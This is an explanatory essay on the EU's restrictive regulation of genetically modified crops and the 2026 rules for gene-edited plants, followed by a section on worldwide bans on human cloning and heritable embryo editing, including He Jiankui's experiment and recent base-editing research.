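A transgenic plant carries a gene from a species it could not breed with. The only modified crop EU farmers grow, a maize called MON810, has a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into maize stems. The other common type tolerates a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Nearly all modified crops in the world have one or both of these traits.

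Gene editing usually adds no foreign gene. A tool such as CRISPR cuts the plant's DNA at a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, and the small error often switches off a gene. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti) reports that 92% of the edits in published applications are small changes of this kind, which standard tests generally can't distinguish from natural mutations. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have also caused random mutations by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals. EU law exempts plants produced this way from its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

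### How the EU approves a crop, and why the votes deadlock

A company that wants to sell a modified seed in the EU applies first to the authorities of one member state. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* sets out the steps that follow:

1. The national authority writes an assessment and sends it to the Commission, which is the EU's executive, and to the other member states.
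2. If any state objects on grounds of risk, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion.
3. The Commission proposes to grant or refuse permission, and a committee of national representatives votes on the proposal.
4. If the committee reaches no decision, the Commission can put the proposal to an appeal committee, also made up of national representatives.
5. If that committee reaches no decision either, the Commission decides.

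Permission lasts for up to ten years and is renewable.

Both committees need a qualified majority to approve or reject a proposal. Since November 2014 this has meant at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstentions count towards neither side. In 2015, Germany, France, Italy and Austria together had 42.4% of the EU's population. If those four abstained, the other 24 states could neither approve nor reject a proposal, even if they all agreed, because they represented only 57.6%.

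*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers votes from 2003 to 2015 on crops that EFSA had judged safe. The first committee reached a qualified majority in one of 61 ballots, and the higher level reached none in 57. At the higher level, Austria and Croatia always voted against approval and the Netherlands always voted for it. Which state was voting explained the votes far better than the type of crop, its modified trait or whether the application was for growing or importing it. Mühlböck and Tosun trace the differences between states to public opinion, party politics and farm interests.

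The deadlock leaves the Commission with an unpopular decision, which it has handled differently for imports and cultivation. It routinely approves imports. In April 2026 it cleared four more modified crops after the states had again failed to agree (Fertilizer Daily's *EU clears four genetically engineered crops for import*, 2026). For cultivation, it put two new kinds of insect-resistant maize to the vote in January 2017. Thirteen states opposed them and eight were in favour, according to the campaign group Sustain in *Narrow majority votes down EC move to extend GM*. The Commission has still not approved either, so in practice a deadlock lets modified crops be imported for feed but not grown in Europe.

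### The halt of 1998 and its aftermath

European shoppers were willing to buy modified food at first. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a purée made from modified tomatoes, with a clear label and a lower price, and for a time it outsold the ordinary kind. But in the same year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Large shipments of unlabelled modified soy also began to arrive from America that year. Sales of the purée fell in late 1998, after a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats, and the supermarkets soon dropped it.

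The EU approved MON810 in April 1998 and then stopped approving new modified crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. In December 2003 member states split over a modified sweetcorn, with six in favour, including Britain and Spain (Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation*, 2003). The labelling and tracing rules came into force in 2004, and that May the Commission approved imports of the sweetcorn, ending the halt.

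In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which together grew most of the world's modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt in approvals. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six member states had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval for them. The halt had already ended, so the ruling changed little, and it led to no new crops in European fields. Canada and Argentina later settled for regular talks with the EU.

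The German chemical company BASF had the only other success. Its Amflora potato produced a single type of starch for paper and glue. BASF first sought approval in 1996, and the Commission granted it in March 2010 after the member states deadlocked. Farmers planted only small areas. In January 2012 BASF stopped selling the potato and announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. In December 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not submitted its final drafts to the committees, but by then the ruling had no effect on planting.

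In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting each state decide for itself. A state can now ask an applicant to leave its territory out of an application, or ban an approved crop on grounds such as land use or social and economic effects, without showing a health risk. The EU hoped that sceptical states, once free to ban crops at home, would stop voting against them for everyone else. Smart and his co-authors doubted this because voting seemed to depend on national attitudes, and the votes of January 2017 proved them right. Nineteen states opted out of growing MON810, according to the French food safety agency Anses in its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026).

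### Modified maize in Spain and imported soy

Spain has grown MON810 since 1998, and nearly all the EU's crop is there. Portugal grows a little, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia gave up after 2016. Figures from ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013), GMWatch's *In 2017 the GM crops planting area in the EU declined*, Inf'OGM's *Europe* and Anses give this record:

| Year | Hectares of MON810 | Where |
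|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 138,543 | Spain only |
| 2016 | 136,338 | Four countries |
| 2017 | 130,571 | Spain and Portugal |
| 2021 | 100,927 | Spain and Portugal |
| 2022 | 69,910 | Spain and Portugal |
| 2023 | 48,225 | Spain and Portugal |
| 2024 | 70,317 | Spain and Portugal |

The US Department of Agriculture's office in Madrid expected Spain to grow almost 70,000 hectares of genetically modified crops in 2025 (Guerrero, 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*).

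Spain's area of genetically modified maize halved without a ban, so the law cannot be the direct cause. Guerrero gives several reasons. Drought cut maize planting, and farmers turned to sunflowers and nut trees. MON810 helps only where the corn borer is common. Food companies pay more for unmodified maize to avoid putting a GMO label on their products. She also calls MON810 obsolete, which is partly because the EU has approved no successor. American farmers have moved on to varieties that combine several traits, but the only modified maize Spanish farmers can buy dates from the 1990s, much as Concorde never got past its first version.

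France is a better test of the law's effect. French farmers planted about 5,000 hectares of MON810 in 2006 and more than 20,000 in 2007. The government banned it in early 2008, and the area fell to zero. Planting was growing fast before the ban, so lack of interest among farmers can't explain its absence since.

Outside Europe, modified crops spread quickly. *Biotech Crop Highlights in 2018* (2020) gives a world total of 1.7 million hectares in 1996, 44 million in 2000 and 192 million in 2018. Growth has since slowed to about 2% a year, which suggests that most farmers who want the existing varieties already grow them. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada have 85% of the area, and soya, maize, cotton and rapeseed make up 99% of the modified crops they grow (Inf'OGM).

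Europe buys a good deal of this harvest. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the EU imported 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal for animal feed, mostly from the United States and Brazil (eFeedLink, 2025). A tonne of beans yields about 0.79 tonnes of meal, so the imports represent about 40 million tonnes of beans. At a typical yield of 3.4 tonnes per hectare, growing them takes nearly 12 million hectares, about 170 times the area of modified maize in the EU. Most of this soy is modified. According to Guerrero, unmodified meal accounts for barely 2% of sales in Spain.

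Such large imports can coexist with public refusal because of the EU's labelling rules. EU law requires a label on food made from modified crops and on sacks of modified feed, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. Supermarkets that promote their own products as free of modified ingredients can therefore sell pork from pigs raised on modified soy. Shoppers can refuse modified ingredients only where there is a label, and manufacturers have mostly removed them from products that would need one, much as sausage makers avoid irradiated pepper.

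### What refusal cost

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, is the best-known estimate of the benefits. It combined 147 studies that compared modified crops with ordinary ones. On average, modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and reduced the quantity of pesticide used by 37%. Yields rose by about 25% for insect-resistant crops and about 9% for herbicide-tolerant ones. Yield gains were also 14 percentage points larger in developing countries, because farmers there often have no other good way to control insects.

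That last result means the averages overstate what Europe gave up, since European farmers already spray or have few corn borers. Critics also object that farmers who adopt new seed first may be better farmers, and not all of the 147 studies allowed for this. They add that weight is a poor measure of a pesticide's toxicity, and that weeds have evolved resistance to glyphosate since many of the studies, so American farmers now spray more herbicide.

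National statistics are the hardest evidence for supporters of modified crops to explain. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign in them that modified crops had changed how fast American yields were rising. The same year *The New York Times* compared North America with western Europe and found no clear yield advantage for North America. It also reported that American herbicide use had risen by 21% since the crops arrived, while French use had fallen by 36%. These comparisons don't refute the field studies, because the regions differ in many other ways, including subsidies and pesticide rules. A modified crop that saves a tenth of the harvest in bad corn borer years would also be hard to detect in a national average. But the comparisons make it unlikely that Europe lost a fifth of its harvest by refusing the crops.

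Estimates for Europe are smaller. The economist Graham Brookes, whose consultancy has worked for the biotechnology industry, calculated that farmers in Spain and Portugal earned an extra €285 million over 21 years by growing MON810, or about €14 million a year. In 2011 Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that EU farmers would gain €443–929 million a year if they could plant modified maize, soya, rapeseed, sugar beet and cotton wherever it would help them. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the value EU farming adds each year.

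In 2022, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated that if Europe adopted modified crops as widely as America has, it would cut emissions by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5% of EU farming emissions. Most of the reduction would come from Europe growing more of its own food, so that farmers abroad would clear less forest. The estimate therefore depends on the yield gains that critics dispute and on a model of how foreign farmers respond to European harvests.

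Refusing genetically modified crops cost European farmers something, but not enough to force a change. Shoppers could see almost no cost, because Europe still imported the feed that kept their meat cheap.

### How refusal travelled

Other countries grew the crops that Europe refused, and some research moved there too. BASF left, and Monsanto said in 2013 that it would seek no more approvals to grow new crops in the EU, which it described as "effectively a conventional seed market". Guerrero reports that companies and universities now run very few field trials in Spain because they see little prospect of selling the results.

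Refusal in some countries also held back planting in others through trade. Monsanto had a herbicide-tolerant wheat ready for American and Canadian farmers, but shelved it in 2004 after growers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their whole crop, since nobody could guarantee to keep modified and ordinary wheat apart. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat in 2020 but did not let farmers sell it until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it. Farmers have grown modified soya for 30 years but have barely begun to grow modified wheat. Biology is probably not the only reason, since most soya is fed to animals while people eat wheat as bread.

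Africa is the most disputed example. In 2002 Zambia turned away American food aid that contained modified maize, though more than two million Zambians were short of food. The government cited risks to health and to its exports to Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe had spread its opposition to modified crops to Africa through aid programmes, campaign groups and trade, and so denied poor farmers a technology that rich ones could do without. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012, soon after a French team claimed that modified maize gave rats tumours. The journal retracted the paper the following year, but Kenya kept the ban until 2022, and lawsuits have held up modified maize there since.

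Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson modelled the effect of EU barriers in 2005 and found that they would reduce sub-Saharan Africa's gains from modified crops only slightly, and that African governments that banned the crops to protect their exports would lose far more than they saved. If that is right, fear of losing European customers did more damage than losing them would have. American supermarkets probably overestimated shoppers' objections to irradiated beef in the same way.

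Some African setbacks had causes outside Europe, however. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton in 2008 and gave it up in 2016 because the fibres were too short to sell for a good price. Seed companies also designed most modified varieties for large farms in temperate countries, so many African farmers had few suitable ones to choose from. South Africa has grown modified maize since the late 1990s, despite trading heavily with Europe. Barriers elsewhere seem to be weakening, since Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops* cites a count of 31 countries growing modified crops in 2024, a record.

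### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the case that supporters of modified crops find most shocking. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000 that they had added genes to rice that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which gives it its colour and which the body turns into vitamin A. According to the World Health Organization, a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to get the seed without paying patent fees.

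Campaigners, especially Greenpeace, opposed golden rice from the start because they saw it as a way to win acceptance for modified crops in general. In 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice.

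That estimate assumes that the rice was ready and that opposition held it back. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue instead that the rice was late mostly because it did not yet work well. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and a better one came only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding it into Asian varieties, reported that its test plants yielded less than the local rice. The inserted gene had landed in a bad spot in the plant's DNA, and breeders had to start again with plants that carried it elsewhere in the DNA.

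Potrykus replies that regulation made the technical problems worse. Regulators approve each insertion separately, at great expense, so the developers had to commit to one early instead of trying many and keeping the best. Both accounts are probably partly right, and nobody has separated the two effects. Vitamin capsules and fortified food were also substitutes for Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without it.

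The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country to approve it for planting. Farmers harvested small crops. Greenpeace and a local farmers' group went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine on the ground that there was no scientific consensus on their safety. Planting stopped, though the government agencies behind the two crops contested the ruling. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already found the rice safe to eat. Developers applied for approval in Bangladesh in 2017, but the regulator there had still not decided when the Philippine court ruled.

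Filipino farmers grow modified maize on more than half a million hectares, mostly for animal feed. Under the same laws, the country's courts have stopped a modified crop meant for children.

### Gene editing and the regulation of 2026

When gene editing arrived, breeders hoped that the EU would exempt edited plants from GMO approval, as it did plants with many random mutations caused by radiation or chemicals. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that edited plants were GMOs, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed. Under the ruling, even a plant with a single edited letter of DNA needed full GMO approval, which Regnault-Roger and colleagues say often costs several tens of millions of euros.

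The Commission concluded in 2021 that the old law did not suit plants made with new genomic techniques, and it proposed a new one in 2023. The proposal nearly failed in December 2025, when the member states that endorsed the final deal represented about 66% of the EU's population, just above the required 65% (Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*). Parliament approved the deal on 17 June 2026.

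The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), numbered 2026/1388, creates two categories. Plants in category 1 are those that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. To qualify, an edited plant must meet several conditions:

- Each insertion or substitution is at most 20 letters of DNA long, unless the inserted sequence comes from a plant that breeders could have crossed with it. Deletions can be any length.
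- No more than three of the small edits fall within any one stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- The total is no more than 20 changes for each copy of the genome. Maize has two copies, so its limit is 40, and bread wheat has six, so its limit is 120.
- The edits are not meant to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

Once officials have verified these points, the plant is exempt from GMO law. Breeders must label the seed and the EU will list it in a public database, but food made from it needs no label. Organic farmers may not use it. Edited plants that fail any of the tests fall into category 2. They stay under GMO law with somewhat lighter requirements, and member states can still ban their cultivation. Transgenic plants are outside the regulation and remain under the old rules.

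*Regulation of NGT plants* (2025), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, argues that counting genetic changes is a poor way to measure risk because risk depends on where the changes are and what they do together. It adds that a developer could use AI to design a powerful combination that stays under the limit of 20 changes. The regulation's defenders can reply that ordinary breeding makes many unplanned changes that nobody checks. That is a good argument for treating NGT plants and conventionally bred plants alike, but it doesn't justify the number 20, which looks more like a compromise than a biological threshold.

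The exclusions for herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants came from Parliament and rest on a different concern. Herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage heavier spraying regardless of how they were bred, and insecticidal ones may harm bees. The rule does not cover conventionally bred plants with the same traits, though it should if these are the reasons for the exclusions.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old law until then (European Commission). The Commission must first adopt detailed rules on how to prove that a plant qualifies, which it plans to do in early 2028 (European Commission, *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*). Parliament or the member states could still object to part of these rules. England, now outside the EU, passed a similar law in 2023 and brought it into use for plants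 in 2025 (Defra, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026).

### What remains capped

Most edited plants, then, face a delay of about ten years, from the 2018 ruling to 2028. Shoppers could still refuse them, but will find them hard to identify because the food will carry no label. Organic brands and supermarkets may advertise that they avoid edited crops, and seed labels will help them avoid those crops. Whether they advertise this is a better guide to how fast the crops will spread than anything in the regulation.

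Transgenic crops remain restricted in the EU. For 28 years, farmers there have had access to only one transgenic maize, which most of them can't legally plant. According to the new regulation's preamble, the rules for transgenic plants don't need to change, and the regulation doesn't open its easier route to the two traits that account for nearly all the modified crops in the world. Modified maize worked in Spain and was spreading in France until the ban, so transgenic crops in Europe meet the conditions for a cap much better than Concorde or irradiated beef. This case is evidence against the broad claim that restrictions only delay a technology, but not against the narrower thesis of Barnett and his colleagues, because Europe had close substitutes.

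The cap limits what European farmers grow, and it has only a modest effect on the world's area of modified crops. EU farmers plant roughly 23 million hectares of maize, rapeseed, soya, sugar beet and cotton. If they used modified seed on 90% of that land, as American farmers do for their main crops, the world's modified area would be about a tenth larger. The indirect effect on crops people eat directly may well be greater, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows how much modified wheat or rice farmers would grow if exporters had not worried about their customers and campaigners had not gone to court.

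## Human cloning and heritable gene editing: near-worldwide prohibition

Farmers outside Europe planted modified crops while European farmers went without, but no country clearly permits human cloning or heritable gene editing, and most countries with a law on the subject forbid them. So far the prohibitions have held almost completely. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned person, and the only known gene-edited children are three whose embryos a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, altered in 2018. But these bans are easy to keep because both techniques would still be dangerous to the child and few doctors would dare to use them. The ban on gene editing may become harder to keep within a few years.

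### Dolly and the cloned monkeys

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, researchers remove the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg and fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. They start the egg dividing with an electric pulse or a chemical, then place the embryo in a surrogate mother. The main difficulty is that a skin or udder cell has switched off many of the genes an embryo needs. The egg has to reset those switches within hours, and usually does so incompletely. Most cloned embryos die, and some that survive to birth have faulty lungs, hearts or immune systems.

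Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland fused 277 eggs with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and those produced one lamb, Dolly, born in July 1996. Women having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually supply 10 to 20 eggs at a time, so collecting 277 human eggs would take 14 to 28 rounds.

Cloning monkeys took two more decades. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported that it had transferred 79 cloned macaque embryos, made with cells from a fetus, to 21 surrogates and obtained two healthy infants. With cells from adult monkeys, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates and got 22 pregnancies and two births, but both infants died soon afterwards. The adult results matter more for human cloning, because copying a particular person would normally require cells taken after birth. In 2024 Chinese researchers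 described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had supplied its embryo with placenta-forming cells from a non-cloned embryo, and it was the only survivor of 11 embryos transferred.

The early steps of cloning also work in human cells. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon cloned human embryos that grew for several days and yielded stem cells, though the researchers never meant to start a pregnancy.

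### Cloning law

The Roslin team announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, and legislators reacted quickly. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998. In 2001 Britain made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Dozens of countries now have similar laws.

A worldwide treaty against human cloning failed even though almost every government opposed the birth of cloned children. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would have banned only cloning to produce a child. The United States, Costa Rica and many others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, because they objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them. Britain, Belgium and others refused to give up the research. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a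 nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

The same dispute is the main reason the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did, because some senators wanted to protect research. President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning in 1997, and more than a dozen states have their own bans. The FDA has said since 1998 that anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission, though Congress has never confirmed this authority.

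### Why nobody has cloned a person

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never let anyone test her DNA. No later claim of a cloned human birth has been verified either.

Law can't be the whole explanation, because many American states and some poorer countries have no statute against cloning. Danger to the child explains much more. If human embryos fared as the Shanghai team's adult-cell embryos did, treating 42 women would result in about 20 miscarriages and stillbirths, two infant deaths and no surviving children. It is hard to imagine a reputable doctor attempting this even where it was legal.

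Demand would be small too. Most infertile couples can have a child through IVF, sometimes with donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would offer something more only to people who have no usable eggs or sperm and don't want a donor, bereaved parents who want a copy of a dead child, and a few who want a copy of themselves. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the benefits of cloning would come too slowly for anyone to be in a hurry.

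Still, the trade in cloned pets is a reason not to put too much weight on lack of demand. The Texas company ViaGen legally sells cloned dogs and cats for about $50,000 each, and Barbra Streisand said in 2018 that two of her dogs were clones. If some people will pay that much to copy an animal they loved, presumably a few would pay to copy a child. ViaGen uses the same basic method that produced Dolly, but its customers accept failed pregnancies in surrogate dogs that would be unacceptable in women, and selling cloned pets does not disgrace the company.

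The danger of human cloning is enough to explain why there are no cloned people, so it is impossible to tell how much the laws have added. Their effect would become clearer if, in monkeys, cloning from adult cells became about as safe as IVF, but that is a long way off.

### How editing an embryo can go wrong

Gene therapy usually changes only some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Researchers typically make a heritable change by injecting the CRISPR editing tool into a fertilised egg, hoping that it will finish editing before the egg divides.

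CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, because another stretch of the genome resembles the target. These off-target changes could disable a healthy gene. A cut in the right place can also do harm, because early human embryos are bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University fertilised healthy eggs with sperm that carried a mutation causing blindness, then used CRISPR to cut out the mutation. Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that the repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some embryos lost long stretches of DNA, and some lost the whole chromosome. *Frequent loss of heterozygosity in CRISPR-Cas9–edited early human embryos* describes similar damage, which more common tests would have missed, around another gene, on chromosome 6.

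The third hazard is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the intended change and others carry a different one or none. It happens when the editor changes only some copies of a gene, or keeps working after the egg has divided. Mosaicism makes the other hazards hard to detect, because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a quarter of an embryo's cells carry a harmful change and the clinic tests five, the chance that all five look normal is 0.75^5, or 24%. If only a tenth carry it, the chance is 59%. The clinic also takes its sample from cells that will mostly form the placenta, and these may differ from the cells that form the child. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2020 that it was hard to envisage any test that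 could show before pregnancy that every cell had been edited correctly.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. A small share of Europeans inherit two broken copies of CCR5 and are highly resistant to the virus. In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019.

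He Jiankui's experiment did little to protect the twin girls from HIV, which was its stated purpose. Clinics can already wash sperm to keep HIV from passing to a child, so the embryos faced very little risk of infection. Neither twin received the mutation that protects some Europeans. One had both copies of the gene altered in ways that nobody had studied, and the other seems to have kept a working copy, which would leave her open to infection. His data showed signs of mosaicism, but he went ahead with the pregnancy. The consent forms described the project as AIDS vaccine development, and a court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents.

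In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. It also fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In January 2026 He Jiankui said that all three gene-edited children were healthy, but Zimmer notes that nobody independent has examined them.

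China had no specific law against what He Jiankui did. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China, India, Ireland and Japan as countries that prohibited it only through guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than statutes. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Scientists condemned the experiment, but many of them did not want a permanent ban. The summit's organising committee said that trials were too risky for now but that it was time to work out a responsible path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes that statement and describes a reply in *Nature* the next year, in which Eric Lander, the CRISPR developers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and others called for a moratorium on heritable editing while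 supporting laboratory research on embryos. The committee of the next summit, in London in 2023, said that neither the evidence of safety nor the public debate was complete.

The prison sentence may have deterred others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. Nobody is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since He Jiankui did, although the tools are cheap and many laboratories know how to use them.

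### Seventy bans and a budget rider

Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and two colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries in 2020. Of these, 70 prohibited heritable editing outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and 31 had no clear policy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. None explicitly allowed it. Darnovsky, who runs the centre and wants strict limits, thought that such wide agreement made a global treaty achievable. The cloning negotiations are a reason for caution, since agreement there was even wider. According to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote that heritable editing was still not allowed in any nation. South Africa issued ethical guidelines in 2024 that seem to contemplate it, although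 its health legislation appears to forbid it.

The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable gene editing through a rider in a spending bill. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Since late 2015, the rider, which is about 100 words long, has barred the FDA from spending money to accept any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The FDA treats such an application as not received, so the 30 days never start. The 2027 spending bill that the House passed on 4 June 2026 includes the rider again, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026).

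A rider lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left the rider out of his draft. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that colleagues persuaded him to restore it as a safeguard until the committees in charge of health policy could act. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, accepted this but objected that the rider blocked every application without case-by-case review. Seven years later Congress still has not passed a permanent law on the question. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while people discussed whether the halt should be temporary or permanent, but he also saw scientists losing interest in that discussion.

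In May 2025 three organisations that represent the gene therapy field asked every country to stop heritable genome editing for ten years. They considered the technique unsafe and medically unnecessary (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They wanted stronger legal bans, no funding or academic rewards for researchers who broke them, and limits on access to the equipment and materials. They repeated the call that November in response to news about start-ups (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

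These organisations have an interest here. Their members develop gene therapies for living patients, and the alliance warns in its statement that a premature attempt on embryos could damage trust in the whole field. Heritable editing might also one day prevent some of the diseases they treat. Their interest doesn't make them wrong about safety, but it helps explain why this taboo is strong, because the people best able to break it have a lot to lose if anyone does.

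### Research under a ban on use

The American rider and most of the 70 bans forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but don't cover laboratory research. In the 2020 count, 11 countries explicitly permitted researchers to edit embryos that would never become children, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), and 56 had no policy. So the bans slow the technique's deployment, but its development continues.

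Britain licenses gene editing of human embryos for research. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that Kathy Niakan's team had used base editing to switch off a gene called NANOG in donated embryos, and found that the embryos could no longer form the cells that become the body. Base editing changes one letter of DNA and nicks only one strand, so it avoids the cut through both strands that embryos repair badly. The team kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, and it would have been illegal to start a pregnancy with one.

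In the same month, Egli's group posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of base editing in fertilised eggs. The group targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin, and compared base editing with ordinary CRISPR at the same sites. They found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the target sites in 23 cells from CRISPR-cut embryos, and none in 117 samples from base-edited embryos.

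The editing was still uneven. Injecting the editor as a protein changed both copies of PCSK9 in 61% of the cells tested, one copy in 23% and neither in 16%. Seven of the nine embryos that could be checked were mosaic. None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA encoding the editor grew past the first few divisions, whereas 8 of the 25 injected with the protein reached a later stage.

*Nature* published the finished study on 9 September, and it was less favourable. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, some experiments edited every cell correctly, but base editing sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, though much less often than CRISPR. It also made stray changes as the embryos developed. Egli said that nobody could yet use the method safely in a clinic, and hoped that the findings would discourage people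 from trying. Štěpán Jeřábek, the first author, says in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the aim was to learn how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way of modifying people. In little more than three months, the best evidence for the safety of base editing had become evidence against using it. That is a good argument for halting use while research continues, because a ban on embryo research would have left both the danger and the promise undiscovered.

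But each improvement from the same research makes a ban harder to defend on safety grounds. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagreed, because his study had shown that the method was toxic. Chinese laboratories have base-edited embryos since 2017.

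Congress does hinder the research in one way, by barring federal money for work that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban has stood for three decades, so private sponsors pay for the work. Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos, helped to fund the Columbia study, and Nucleus Genomics, which predicts traits such as height and intelligence from embryos' DNA, will support the next stage. The ban was meant to keep the government out of embryo research, but it has also given companies with commercial interests more say in it.

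### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has permitted one heritable change to embryos, called mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. To perform the donation, a Newcastle team fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg, removes the chromosomes from both, and puts the parents' chromosomes into the donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria. This is a form of nuclear transfer, but the child is not a clone, because the chromosomes come from a newly fertilised egg.

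Newcastle researchers had a licence to study mitochondrial donation in 2005. Parliament legalised its use in 2015, after several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and the regulator must approve each case. In July 2025, twenty years after the first licence, the team reported eight children by seven mothers, all healthy at birth. In six, their mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA was greatly reduced or almost absent, and doctors thought the levels in the other two were too low to cause disease.

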